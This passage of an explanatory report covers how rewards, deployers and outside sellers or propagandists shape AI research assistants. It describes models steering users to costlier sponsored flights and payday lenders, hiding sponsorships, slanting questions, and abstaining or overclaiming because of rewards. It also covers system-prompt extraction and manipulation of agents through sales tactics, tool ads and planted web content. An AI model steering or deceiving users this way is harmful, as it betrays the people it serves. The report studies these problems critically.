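| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / "don't know" | Qwen: right / wrong / "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
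| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The first row matches the theory. With four real options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a model never does better by abstaining, and neither model abstained. As the reward rose, both abstained more. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 39.3% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell by about 13 percentage points. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

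Training made Granite abstain more than the reward justified. When abstaining earned 0 points, it answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right. Answers that accurate would earn 0.43 points each on average, more than the 0.3 it got for abstaining in the last row, yet there it stopped answering altogether.

On maths problems without multiple-choice options, the same method failed in the other direction. Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so there were hardly any such answers to reward, and after training it never abstained. It did get better at the maths, with 66% right and 34% wrong. The researchers then taught another copy to abstain by replacing 30% of its example answers with "I don't know" before reinforcement learning. That copy was wrong only 26% of the time but right only 35% of the time, which few users would accept for most questions.

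Rewarding a search agent for abstaining creates another problem, because "I don't know" might mean that no good evidence exists or that the agent didn't look. If the reward is generous and searching takes effort, the easiest course is to abstain at once. Sun and colleagues describe a method called BAPO that limits this problem by rewarding the model for admitting uncertainty only if none of its sampled attempts at the question found the right answer. The homeowner's assistant would then get no reward for giving up on a question that it could sometimes answer by searching properly.

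Search agents can also learn not to answer, even when training doesn't reward it. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents with an F1 reward, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. Wrong and missing answers both scored 0. During training, the agents' overall scores sometimes collapsed because they stopped answering, while the answers they did give stayed about as accurate as before.

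This is consistent with the argument that guessing never scores worse than not answering. That argument is about which behaviour scores highest, and training doesn't always produce that behaviour. When a model almost never gets a question right, guessing scores hardly more on average than not answering, so the reward only weakly encourages it to answer.

Deducting 0.1 points when an agent didn't search and 0.1 when it didn't answer fixed the collapse. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average share of exactly correct answers rose from 39.1% to 42.9%. Penalizing agents for not answering is the opposite of rewarding abstention, and it worked because these agents answered too rarely rather than too readily.

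The same study shows that research depth depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward. On single-fact questions, an agent trained with an algorithm called PPO made 1.96 searches on average, and one trained with the older REINFORCE algorithm made 1.02. Both were right 52% of the time, so the extra searches did not improve accuracy. They were an artifact of a technical choice in training that users would not hear about.

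### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all these experiments used trivia, maths or exam questions, for which software can check the answer. Nobody has an answer key for questions like which heat pump a particular homeowner should buy. To train a model on questions of this kind, a developer needs people or another AI to judge the answers, and the model learns to produce whatever the judges reward.

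Automated graders can favour confident answers. WildBench, one of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer containing invented facts. Kalai and colleagues also warn that AI graders sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

Even a fixed answer key can reward unjustified confidence. While preparing SeekBench, Shao and colleagues found questions such as "Who developed the CPU?", where an agent got full marks for answering "John von Neumann". GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer because the information it had seen mentioned several people and didn't identify any one of them as the developer. The researchers removed such questions from their tests, but a model trained on them learns to sound certain.

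There is less evidence about human judges. The voters in Yang's audit favoured longer answers but showed no clear preference for better news sources, so a model trained on their votes would mostly learn to write more. But these voters were volunteers comparing two answers, and a company can pay trained raters to open every link.

Rewarding the number of citations would probably be worse than ignoring them. A rater who counts links without opening them gives three sales pages the same credit as three independent tests, and the sales pages are easier to find. In a roughly parallel experiment by Guo and colleagues, the use of irrelevant evidence rose from 11.3% to 28.9% when the reward measured only the influence of search results. But they didn't test citation counts, and their agents were far smaller than those in commercial products.

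Some evidence from stronger agents is consistent with rewards that ignore how much checking a task needs. In Liu and colleagues' documentation tests, agents put hardly any more effort into harder tasks. The correlation between effort and difficulty was about 0.03, whether the researchers measured effort in text processed or actions taken. Some agents stopped investigating early and then spent a long time polishing what they had written, so a long log is poor evidence of deep research.

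Liu and colleagues suggest that coarse rewards may explain why their agents stopped investigating too soon, but didn't test this. The agents may instead lack the skill of recognising when they have enough evidence. Both explanations could be true, since a reward that is the same for a well-timed stop and a lucky one gives a model little chance to learn that skill.

The direction of the error depends on the reward, so knowing that a company used reinforcement learning isn't enough to predict it. The homeowner's three sales pages could result from a high penalty for searching or from a grader who accepted any three links. Lowering the penalty should help in the first case, but in the second it might only bring the homeowner more sales pages.

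## What happens when the deployer wants something the user does not?

The homeowner's three sales pages may be what the deployer wanted. If a heat-pump retailer runs the assistant, it can use the system prompt to request answers that favour its own products, and developers train their models to follow most deployer instructions.

When researchers asked models to favour a company's sponsors, most did, even though the sponsor's product cost far more, and many did not disclose the sponsorship. But models responded very differently to the same request, so a deployer's instructions rarely fully explain an answer.

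### How a deployer shapes the research

The system prompt is the most direct route. In a sentence or two, a deployer can name products to promote or subjects to avoid.

A deployer can also control which sources the assistant uses. The retailer could limit the assistant's searches to its partners' websites, or tell it to ignore a review site that criticised one of the retailer's pumps. Every link in the answer would still be genuine, and the homeowner wouldn't know what the assistant had skipped.

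A third route is paid placement, where an advertiser pays for its product to appear beside the answer or inside it.

A deployer trying to save money can also make research worse without favouring any product. Besides capping searches, it may choose a cheaper model or cut the time a model spends reasoning. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at its two quicker settings because users seemed to prefer faster responses. It accidentally shortened the Extended setting too, so people who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February.

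Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences and c is the context. The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends x under a particular intervention, π, and the second is the probability without any. If the retailer's assistant recommends the house brand in 70% of conversations with the system prompt and 30% without it, the prompt's influence is 40 percentage points. The homeowner sees a single answer, which isn't enough to estimate either probability.

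### Narrowing a service and working against its user

Some of a deployer's influence is harmless. A bank's assistant that discusses only the bank's own accounts does what most customers expect, and they can look elsewhere for a comparison. It would work against them if it called the bank's account the best in the country and implied that it had checked the others.

The two developers with the most detailed published rules both try to draw this line. In OpenAI's Model Spec, a deployer's instructions outrank a user's, and OpenAI's own rules outrank both. A recipe app's assistant may therefore decline to discuss sports news. In another example, the model is supposed to comply when a shop called Acme tells it not to bring up other stores and to steer customers towards Acme's products without disparaging competitors.

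OpenAI gives deployers this freedom on the theory that those who restrict users too much will lose customers. That reasoning makes sense for restrictions that users notice. Someone who asks the recipe app about football can tell that it won't help, but the homeowner can't see that a critical review is missing.

The Spec also has gaps in its protections for users. It forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other AI companies, but it doesn't forbid helping a shop to sell. It also forbids the model to steer users towards "an agenda of its own" by selective emphasis or concealing relevant facts. A shop's sales targets are the deployer's agenda, so this rule doesn't clearly cover them.

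Other rules are more useful to the homeowner. The model may politely push back on an instruction that runs against the user's best interests. If someone asks about its confidential instructions, it should decline to answer rather than lie. It should also usually tell the user when instructions conflict. For example, if a deployer allows only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, the model should say it can't use miles and give the distance in kilometres.

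These rules are from the October 2025 version. OpenAI revised the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and mentioned no change to deployers' authority in its summaries of the revisions.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, by Askell and Carlsmith, lets deployers, which it calls operators, restrict and adjust what Claude does, but not turn Claude against its users' basic interests. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can seek help elsewhere, and it should not deceive them in ways that harm their interests.

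Both sets of rules allow the heat-pump retailer to tell its assistant to recommend only pumps it stocks. Anthropic's rules forbid the retailer from having the assistant deny a known fault. An instruction to put partner brands first is harder to judge, because its effect depends on what the assistant says about the other brands and whether it mentions the partnership.

### The sponsored flight

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of instruction on 23 models from seven families. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking website, with a system prompt in one of three similar wordings. One wording said "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines" and named three airlines, chosen at random. The results didn't differ significantly between wordings.

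A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had two to choose from. The sponsored flight cost between $1,200 and $1,500, and the other cost between $500 and $699. Based on the midpoints of these ranges, $1,350 and about $600, the sponsored flight typically cost more than double, though Wu and colleagues describe it as almost twice as expensive.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. The researchers recorded how often the model brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and how often it then failed to say that the alternative was sponsored. The table covers five of the models, with ranges showing how the results varied with the customer's apparent wealth and, where tested, the use of step-by-step reasoning.

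| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up when the customer had chosen another | Didn't disclose the sponsorship when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 31–99% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did the best of these five on the first measure and the worst on the last. Its 28% rate of recommending the sponsored flight is an average of two very different results. With extended thinking, it almost never recommended that flight, so the rate without extended thinking must have been about 56%.

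Across all the models and settings in the second experiment, models failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The lowest rate was 19%, for Grok 3 with wealthier customers. The system prompt had no instruction to hide or disclose the sponsorship. Models that left it out were therefore not following an order, but they may have done so only because nothing in the prompt called for mentioning it. Models hid the price much less often, in 21% of cases on average, and an AI judge found no false statements about the flights.

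Customers who seemed well off got worse advice. Models recommended the sponsored flight to them 64.1% of the time on average, compared with 48.6% for customers who seemed poorer. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 2 for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper gives three different rates for Gemini with poorer customers: 27%, 0% and, in an appendix, 8%. Only the appendix's figures, 8% for poorer customers and 65% for wealthier ones, fit both the 57-point gap and Gemini's 37% average.

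Wealth may not be the only cause of the gap, because the two groups also had different reasons for travelling. The wealthier customers wanted to attend a concert or take a holiday, while the poorer ones had to deal with a landlord or look after a relative. A model may have been more careful with a customer in trouble, whatever their income.

In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's stated wealth and the website's commission directly. They modelled the probability of recommending the sponsored flight as

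P = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ)

where σ converts any number into a probability, cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary flights, w is the customer's wealth and r is the commission rate. A large β means that the model responds to how much the extra cost matters to the customer, and a large γ means that it responds to what the website earns. With the two terms on a comparable scale, Gemini 3 Pro had a β of 2.57 and a γ of 0.01, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning had 0.81 and 0.35. Most models likewise responded more to the customer's wealth than to the commission.

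This suggests that the models were mostly complying with a request and that few were trying to maximise the website's profit. The evidence is limited because the equation predicted most models' choices poorly, and because some models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly make a difference.

Even when the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, models recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did so 82.3% of the time.

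It is debatable how much the models are to blame for this. The instruction to prioritise sponsors was mild, but a model that had to name one flight could reasonably conclude that the deployer wanted the sponsored one. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should give the deployer's wishes priority. In some runs of the first experiment, the prompt also barred the model from adding anything else to its answer, so it could not mention the cheaper flight without disobeying.

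Other results are harder to excuse. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

In a separate test, ten models had a system prompt with instructions to promote two payday lenders, but only when the model believed it was "necessary for the user's benefit". The users had money problems, such as being short of rent or unable to afford a brother's insulin. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the lenders in at most 1% of its answers, while each of the other nine models did so in more than 60%. The deployer had put the user's benefit first, so these nine models either misjudged what would help or disregarded the condition.

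Companies have since replaced the models in this study, and newer models may behave better or worse. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, a month before the paper came out. Wu and colleagues also report no runs without the sponsorship request, so readers can't do the subtraction that Qiu and Mei did. Most of the effect probably comes from the request, though, because few assistants would pick the flight at double the price if nobody had asked them to favour it.

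### What steering does to people's choices

A recommendation harms the user only if the user acts on it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how often people do, using 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly designated one in five displayed books as "sponsored", so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

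Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five models.

| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
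| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format alone made little difference. The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled with the instruction to persuade, and labels didn't significantly reduce it, which matters for any remedy that relies on disclosure. The accuracy figures are low mainly because most people noticed no promotion and so scored zero. When people in the plain persuasion condition did notice it, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

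The chatbots rarily invented facts. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them flatly. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model played down the alternatives more, but the researchers didn't vary these tactics, so they can't be sure of the cause. An assistant could do the same to the homeowner by researching one pump thoroughly and skimming a page about the other, which would look like uneven research depth.

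It is less clear that participants were worse off. In every condition, roughly a third kept their book instead of swapping it for $1, with no significant differences. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer kept theirs in the persuasion conditions. The sponsored books were randomly selected from popular titles, so steering someone to one did little harm, but choosing the wrong heating system would be much more expensive.

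Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the flight study, they recommended the sponsor much less often than Grok 4.1 Fast did. In the book study, Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models in any condition. The studies measured different things, but plausibly models differ most when the deployer's request leaves them some discretion, and a direct order to persuade leaves very little.

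A deployer can also influence a user's choice before the assistant recommends anything, by controlling which question the assistant asks. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), one AI model asks a simulated shopper a question, and a second model recommends one of two products without knowing which is sponsored.

In one of Li's examples, a shopper is choosing between two pairs of headphones. A scores 9 out of 10 on its best feature and 4 for comfort. B, the sponsor's pair, scores 4 on A's best feature and 10 for comfort, and they tie on battery life. The assistant asks "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" but doesn't ask about A's best feature. A shopper who cares mostly about that feature, and a little about comfort, truthfully answers "comfort", and the second AI model then recommends B. By Li's scoring, this shopper would get a value of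 0.760 from A and 0.525 from B.

Li compared three kinds of instruction in 40 test cases. The shopper ended up with the sponsored product 40% of the time when the first model had neutral instructions, and equally often when it was told that the platform would benefit from a sale but that it should remain helpful. The figure rose to 70% when the model was told to ask about the sponsor's strength and omit the rival's. This third version left the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

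The mild request had no effect here, whereas a mild request was enough in most of Wu and colleagues' tests. Li used a newer model, which only asked the question and so never had to choose between the shopper and the sponsor. The shoppers and their preferences were invented, so the 30-point increase shows that the method can work but is little evidence of how often companies use it.

An auditor who checked only the final recommendation would probably miss this kind of steering. An AI judge examined 20 of the conversations with slanted questions and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. It detected the steering only when it also checked whether the question had covered the relevant trade-off.

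### Advertising in ChatGPT and Google's products

By the companies' own descriptions, advertising in the main consumer products is more restrained than in these experiments. Qiu and Mei reviewed those descriptions as of May 2026 and found that the companies generally keep ads visibly separate from the AI's answer.

OpenAI was testing ads in ChatGPT for eligible users of the free version and the Go subscription, but not for users of its other paid plans. Labelled ads appear below the answer, and OpenAI says they don't influence it. Advertisers bid in an auction that weighs each bid by the ad's relevance to the conversation, and they pay per thousand views or per click. Personalised ads may also draw on the user's past chats.

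Google shows ads above and below its AI Overviews and, in some countries, within them. The ads come from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns, and Google ranks them with its existing auction systems. Qiu and Mei found no official description of paid ads in the Gemini app.

Other companies have made different choices. Microsoft places ads below Copilot's answers and uses the whole conversation to select them. Perplexity sells products through its assistant but says companies can't pay to appear in its listings. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads and of product placements that users didn't ask for.

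Qiu and Mei knew of no company that publicly described auctioning space inside generated text, although researchers have proposed several ways to do it. The condition in the book experiment closest to today's ads is probably the chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally. That chatbot had little effect on people's choices.

Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's statement that ads don't influence answers. Comparing a free account with ads to a paid account without them would not isolate the effect, because the two can also differ in model, reasoning time and search index. The companies' policies don't bind a retailer or travel site that builds its own assistant on one of their models. Such a business can put a list of sponsors in the assistant's system prompt, as Wu and colleagues did, and its customers would have no easy way to find out.

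### Two Grok episodes

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, twice handled sources in a way that seemed to favour its owner, and the two cases appear to have had different causes.

In February 2025, users got Grok 3 to reveal its system prompt, which included an instruction to ignore all sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it. A user who asked who spreads misinformation would have received an answer that ignored those sources, with no sign that they had been left out. The cause was a deployer's instruction, even if the company's leaders hadn't approved it.

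In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. When the programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts about it. Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to do this. He reported that the result was very different when the question was whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support.

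xAI's explanation was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. But it knew that it was Grok, made by xAI, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with them. Willison's rewording fits this account, since only the question about Grok's own view gave it a reason to look for an owner's view. Nobody outside xAI can rule out that training had also rewarded agreement with Musk, and the company had an obvious interest in the more innocent explanation. If xAI is right, the behaviour was a training artifact, and no deployer had asked for it.

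The two episodes looked much alike to users, since both times Grok's choice of sources protected or promoted Musk's position. xAI also fixed both by editing the system prompt, deleting a line in February and adding an instruction in July for Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Changing the system prompt can therefore stop a behaviour that the prompt didn't cause. To blame the deployer's instructions, an investigator needs to find the instruction and show that the behaviour disappears without it.

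## How do outsiders steer what an assistant reads and recommends?

The homeowner's assistant could recommend the pump whose maker paid the most for attention, even if nobody put a sponsor in the system prompt. Sellers pay marketplaces for prominent positions and write web pages for assistants to find. Propagandists also publish false stories in bulk for assistants to find, and attackers hide instructions inside pages.

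Some of the clearest evidence is for ordinary sales tactics, the most open of these methods. In simulated marketplaces, they cut the share of runs in which agents bought the best product from 79% to 17%. Optimised pages and propaganda seem to work mainly on questions that few other sources cover.

### Ordinary selling on a marketplace

For *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces modelled on real ones, including a general store, a food-delivery service and a site for short-term lodging. An AI agent received a shopping request, browsed the site and placed an order. In each of the 52 tasks, exactly one product met all the user's requirements and was also the best on every preference, such as low weight or long battery life, so nobody had to weigh trade-offs to decide whether the agent had bought the right product.

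Each task had two versions with the same request, products and prices. In the control version, the site promoted nothing. In the steered version, it used eight sales tactics to promote six randomly chosen products, which never included the best one. Everything the site displayed was true, and the agent could always find the full price before paying.

Five models from different companies bought the best product in 78.6% of control runs and 17.3% of steered runs. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Li and colleagues also tested the tactics one at a time on that model in the general store, with 60 runs each:

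| Tactic | What the site did | Bought the best product |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% |
| Sponsored placement | Put promoted products in labelled slots near the top | 63% |
| Preferential ranking | Listed promoted products first by default | 75% |
| Drip pricing | Showed a base price first and the full price later | 83% |
| Defaults and bundles | Preselected add-ons or upgrades | 90% |
| Promotional framing | Added discount badges and reference prices | 93% |
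| Friction | Required extra steps to reach other products | 95% |
| Trust signals | Added badges and displayed ratings more prominently | 97% |
| Scarcity and popularity | Showed low stock or high demand | 98% |
| All eight | | 52% |

The two tactics that control what an agent sees first did the most damage. The effects of scarcity and trust cues were small enough that they could be due to chance. The losses from using each of the eight tactics separately add up to 105 percentage points, but using them all together caused a reduction of only 48 points, so they probably exploit many of the same weaknesses.

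The results don't show how often agents fail in real shops, where the promoted product is sometimes the right one. But real shops may also use fake reviews and other deceptive tactics that the researchers left out.

### Three weaknesses in the agents

Li and colleagues read 200 records of agents shopping and identified three weaknesses, which they then tested separately.

Researchers use the term "premature search closure" for an agent stopping after it has seen a few acceptable options. To test for it, they moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Agents opened the product's page in 45 of 60 runs before the move and in all 60 afterwards, while purchases rose from 0 to 48. The extra visits can't explain the jump, because none of the 45 earlier visits led to a purchase. Agents may have treated the slot as a recommendation, or seen the product first and stopped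 before comparing it with better ones.

A larger catalogue, with 2,112 products on 88 pages, made this much worse. GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort found the best product in 90% of control runs. In all 50 steered runs, it stopped on page 1 and bought an acceptable but inferior product. The best product wasn't on page 1 in the control version either, so the agent was able to search further, but it didn't when page 1 was full of acceptable promoted products.

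Another weakness is "objective drift", in which the agent adopts a priority the user never stated. The researchers gave the agent two equally important preferences and varied only their order. When preference A came first, the agent chose the product that was best on A from those it had inspected in 45 of 50 runs. When B came first, it chose the best on B in 41 of 50. A homeowner who wants a pump that is "quiet and cheap to run" could get different advice from one who wants it "cheap to run and quiet". A seller's choice of what to emphasise might also affect the agent's decision, though this experiment didn't test that.

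Agents also committed to a purchase before confirming an important fact. In 23 failed runs, an agent found the best product but rejected it after misreading, forgetting or misjudging something, most often by confusing the list price with the price the buyer would pay. Sellers can exploit this through drip pricing, which reveals the full price late. When this was the only tactic used, the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, always the drip-priced one.

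### What better checking repaired

To address these weaknesses, Li and colleagues built a scaffold with two additions. Before browsing, the model turns the request into a fixed list of requirements and preferences that includes only the priorities the user stated. Before buying, it can call a checking tool that prompts it for evidence that it has seen all the options and that no missing fact could change the choice.

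For comparison, they put much the same advice into the prompt of an agent without these additions.

| Steered test | Ordinary agent | Advice in the prompt | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| General store, GPT-5.6 Terra at low effort | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| Large catalogue, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort | 0.0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |

The agent with the advice took 2.2 times as long as the ordinary one, and the new scaffold took 2.6 times as long, so extra effort explains little of the improvement. On the large catalogue, the checking tool alone reached 66.7% and the fixed list alone reached 6.7%, although each figure comes from only 15 runs.

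The tool has an advantage on a marketplace because the site usually displays the number of results or pages. The agent can quote that total to show that it has checked everything. The open web has no such total, so the homeowner's assistant could never prove that it had read every relevant page about heat pumps. It would need a looser test, and nobody knows how much of the improvement would remain under that test.

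Weaker models also struggle to follow the procedure. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B never bought the best product with the ordinary scaffold and did so in only 4.2% of runs with the new one. Li and colleagues raised this to 22.9% by training the model on examples from GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used types of product that were not in the second stage of training, so what the model learned applied beyond the products in that stage.

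### Advertisements that arrive through tools

An agent on a shopping site can read the word "Sponsored", but advertising can also reach it through software that the user never sees. Many agents connect to outside tools, such as product searches, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Whoever runs a tool's server can add paid items to its results. The model's answer may then include or omit those items, and may leave out any label they carried.

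In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues looked for such ads and found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 openly accessible servers, or 0.57% (*Ads for Agents*, 2026). Of these, 226 returned ads in response to test queries. This is a minimum, because the researchers couldn't call every tool, and about 160,000 more servers required a login.

The ads are rare but poorly labelled. Only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Many servers also chose ads to suit the query. When the researchers kept a query's subject but changed its purpose, for instance to making a purchase, the overlap between the sets of ads fell by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The labelling didn't change. A homeowner who asks where to buy a heat pump could therefore get different paid links from one who asks how heat pumps work.

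Most of the ads that server operators inserted were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission if someone buys. An operator can attach such a link to a result the server would have returned anyway, so it doesn't prove that money changed the selection. Sponsored items can change the selection or its order, but the researchers found them on only nine servers.

Pouryousef and colleagues identified 173 advertising networks that target agents, but operators inserted the ads themselves on about half of the 226 servers. A labelling rule for the networks alone would therefore miss many ads. The researchers propose that servers attach a standard tag to each paid item that names the advertiser, explains why the item was selected and gives the link's destination. The user's app could then display the tag regardless of what the model wrote. Operators who don't label their ads now might also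 leave out the tag, but auditors could compare their declarations with the links.

### Pages written for AI to cite

Sellers also try to influence which pages an assistant finds in an ordinary web search, and a growing industry called generative engine optimisation advises them on how to do it. Common recommendations include adding lists of frequently asked questions, summary boxes, author details and machine-readable labels to web pages.

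*Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) cites an early finding by Aggarwal and colleagues that adding statistics, citations and quotations can raise a page's visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. But their test gave the model a fixed set of sources, whereas in practice the assistant's search must first retrieve the page.

In their study of home internet, Chen and Koudas tested the usual advice for getting pages cited on live AI search engines. Across websites, pages with a list of frequently asked questions received 18.1% more citations, but between pages of the same website the difference was −3.4%, which isn't distinguishable from zero. The websites that AI engines cite most also use these lists more often, so the first figure is misleading. The apparent benefits of summary boxes, author details, machine-readable labels and page speed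 also disappeared when pages of the same website were compared.

Together, the page features the study measured explained 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website. How often ChatGPT's search returned a page, and how high the page ranked in the results, explained 32%. The researchers only observed existing pages, so these are associations. Even so, they give a seller little reason to pay for summary boxes.

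Matching users' questions is still the exception. A page whose best paragraph was one standard deviation closer to those questions got 15.5% more citations. A seller can answer a buyer's question honestly, but it can also answer with a ranked list that puts its own product first. According to *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, 59% of the pages that AI engines cited were articles or other content, and 35.7% of those, or about a fifth of all citations, were "best X" lists.

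*GEOHunter* (2026) traced a network in China that places such lists for its clients. The title of a typical list is a question, such as which brand of liver-support tablets is best, and the text ranks several brands with the client's at the top. On the network's main accounts on the video site Bilibili, these lists rose from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were beginning to search the web. A pilot study found that assistants had cited 106 lists linked to the network, though a citation doesn't show that the list changed what the assistant recommended.

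Placed lists probably help obscure brands most. Chen and Koudas repeated their study with small vendors of business software, about which the model behind ChatGPT had little information. The odds that ChatGPT's answer named a vendor were about 40 times as high when it cited a third-party page that named the vendor, compared with about four times as high for the well-known internet providers. An unknown heat-pump maker could therefore gain more from a favourable list than a famous maker could, because the model has little other information about it.

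### Propaganda written for retrieval

Propagandists have a similar opportunity when no reliable outlet has covered a subject. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) described about 150 sites covering 49 countries, which mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), and apparently aimed them more at language models than at human readers.

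In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for not separating claims that chatbots repeated from those they flagged as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, mostly in answers to narrow questions on subjects that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. Researchers call such gaps data voids.

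Greene and Shapiro have since run a much larger test, described in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). They put 6,000 automatically generated questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

Other studies found higher rates with harder questions. The think tank Demos tested chatbots on 50 lurid claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation that poses as a human rights group and is under EU sanctions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported that 16.6% of the answers served the operation's aims, while 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. Miller, who led the research, adds in *AI Manipulation*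 (2026) that models cited the group's content through 437 different links, so one source could look like many. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model that was never the public version of ChatGPT.

Assistants repeat contested or false claims at the highest rates when the claims are chosen because no mainstream outlet has covered them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such claims. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of their answers, but often with a warning. Claude presented it as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. When asked whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye, Mistral said yes in some runs and said there was no evidence in others. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation.

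Greene and Shapiro's study is the best guide to how often people will come across such propaganda, because it is by far the largest and includes ordinary questions. GDI's figures show what can happen in the worst case. The studies don't really contradict each other, since their questions differ so much.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids, rather than manipulation, explain most of the problem. I think the two overlap for assistants that search the web, because a propagandist creates a data void by inventing an event that no reliable outlet has covered.

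 The network then only needs to be the first to publish, and the assistant's search does the rest.

Blocking known propaganda sites is a partial remedy at best. When GDI excluded 191 of them from Claude's searches, the sites appeared in one of 34 matched answers, down from 30. Claude agreed with the false claims about as often as before, though the sample was too small to detect a modest difference. This may be because other websites repeated the same stories.

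Search engines, often the alternative to chatbots, have the same problem. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the falsehoods. They left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often.

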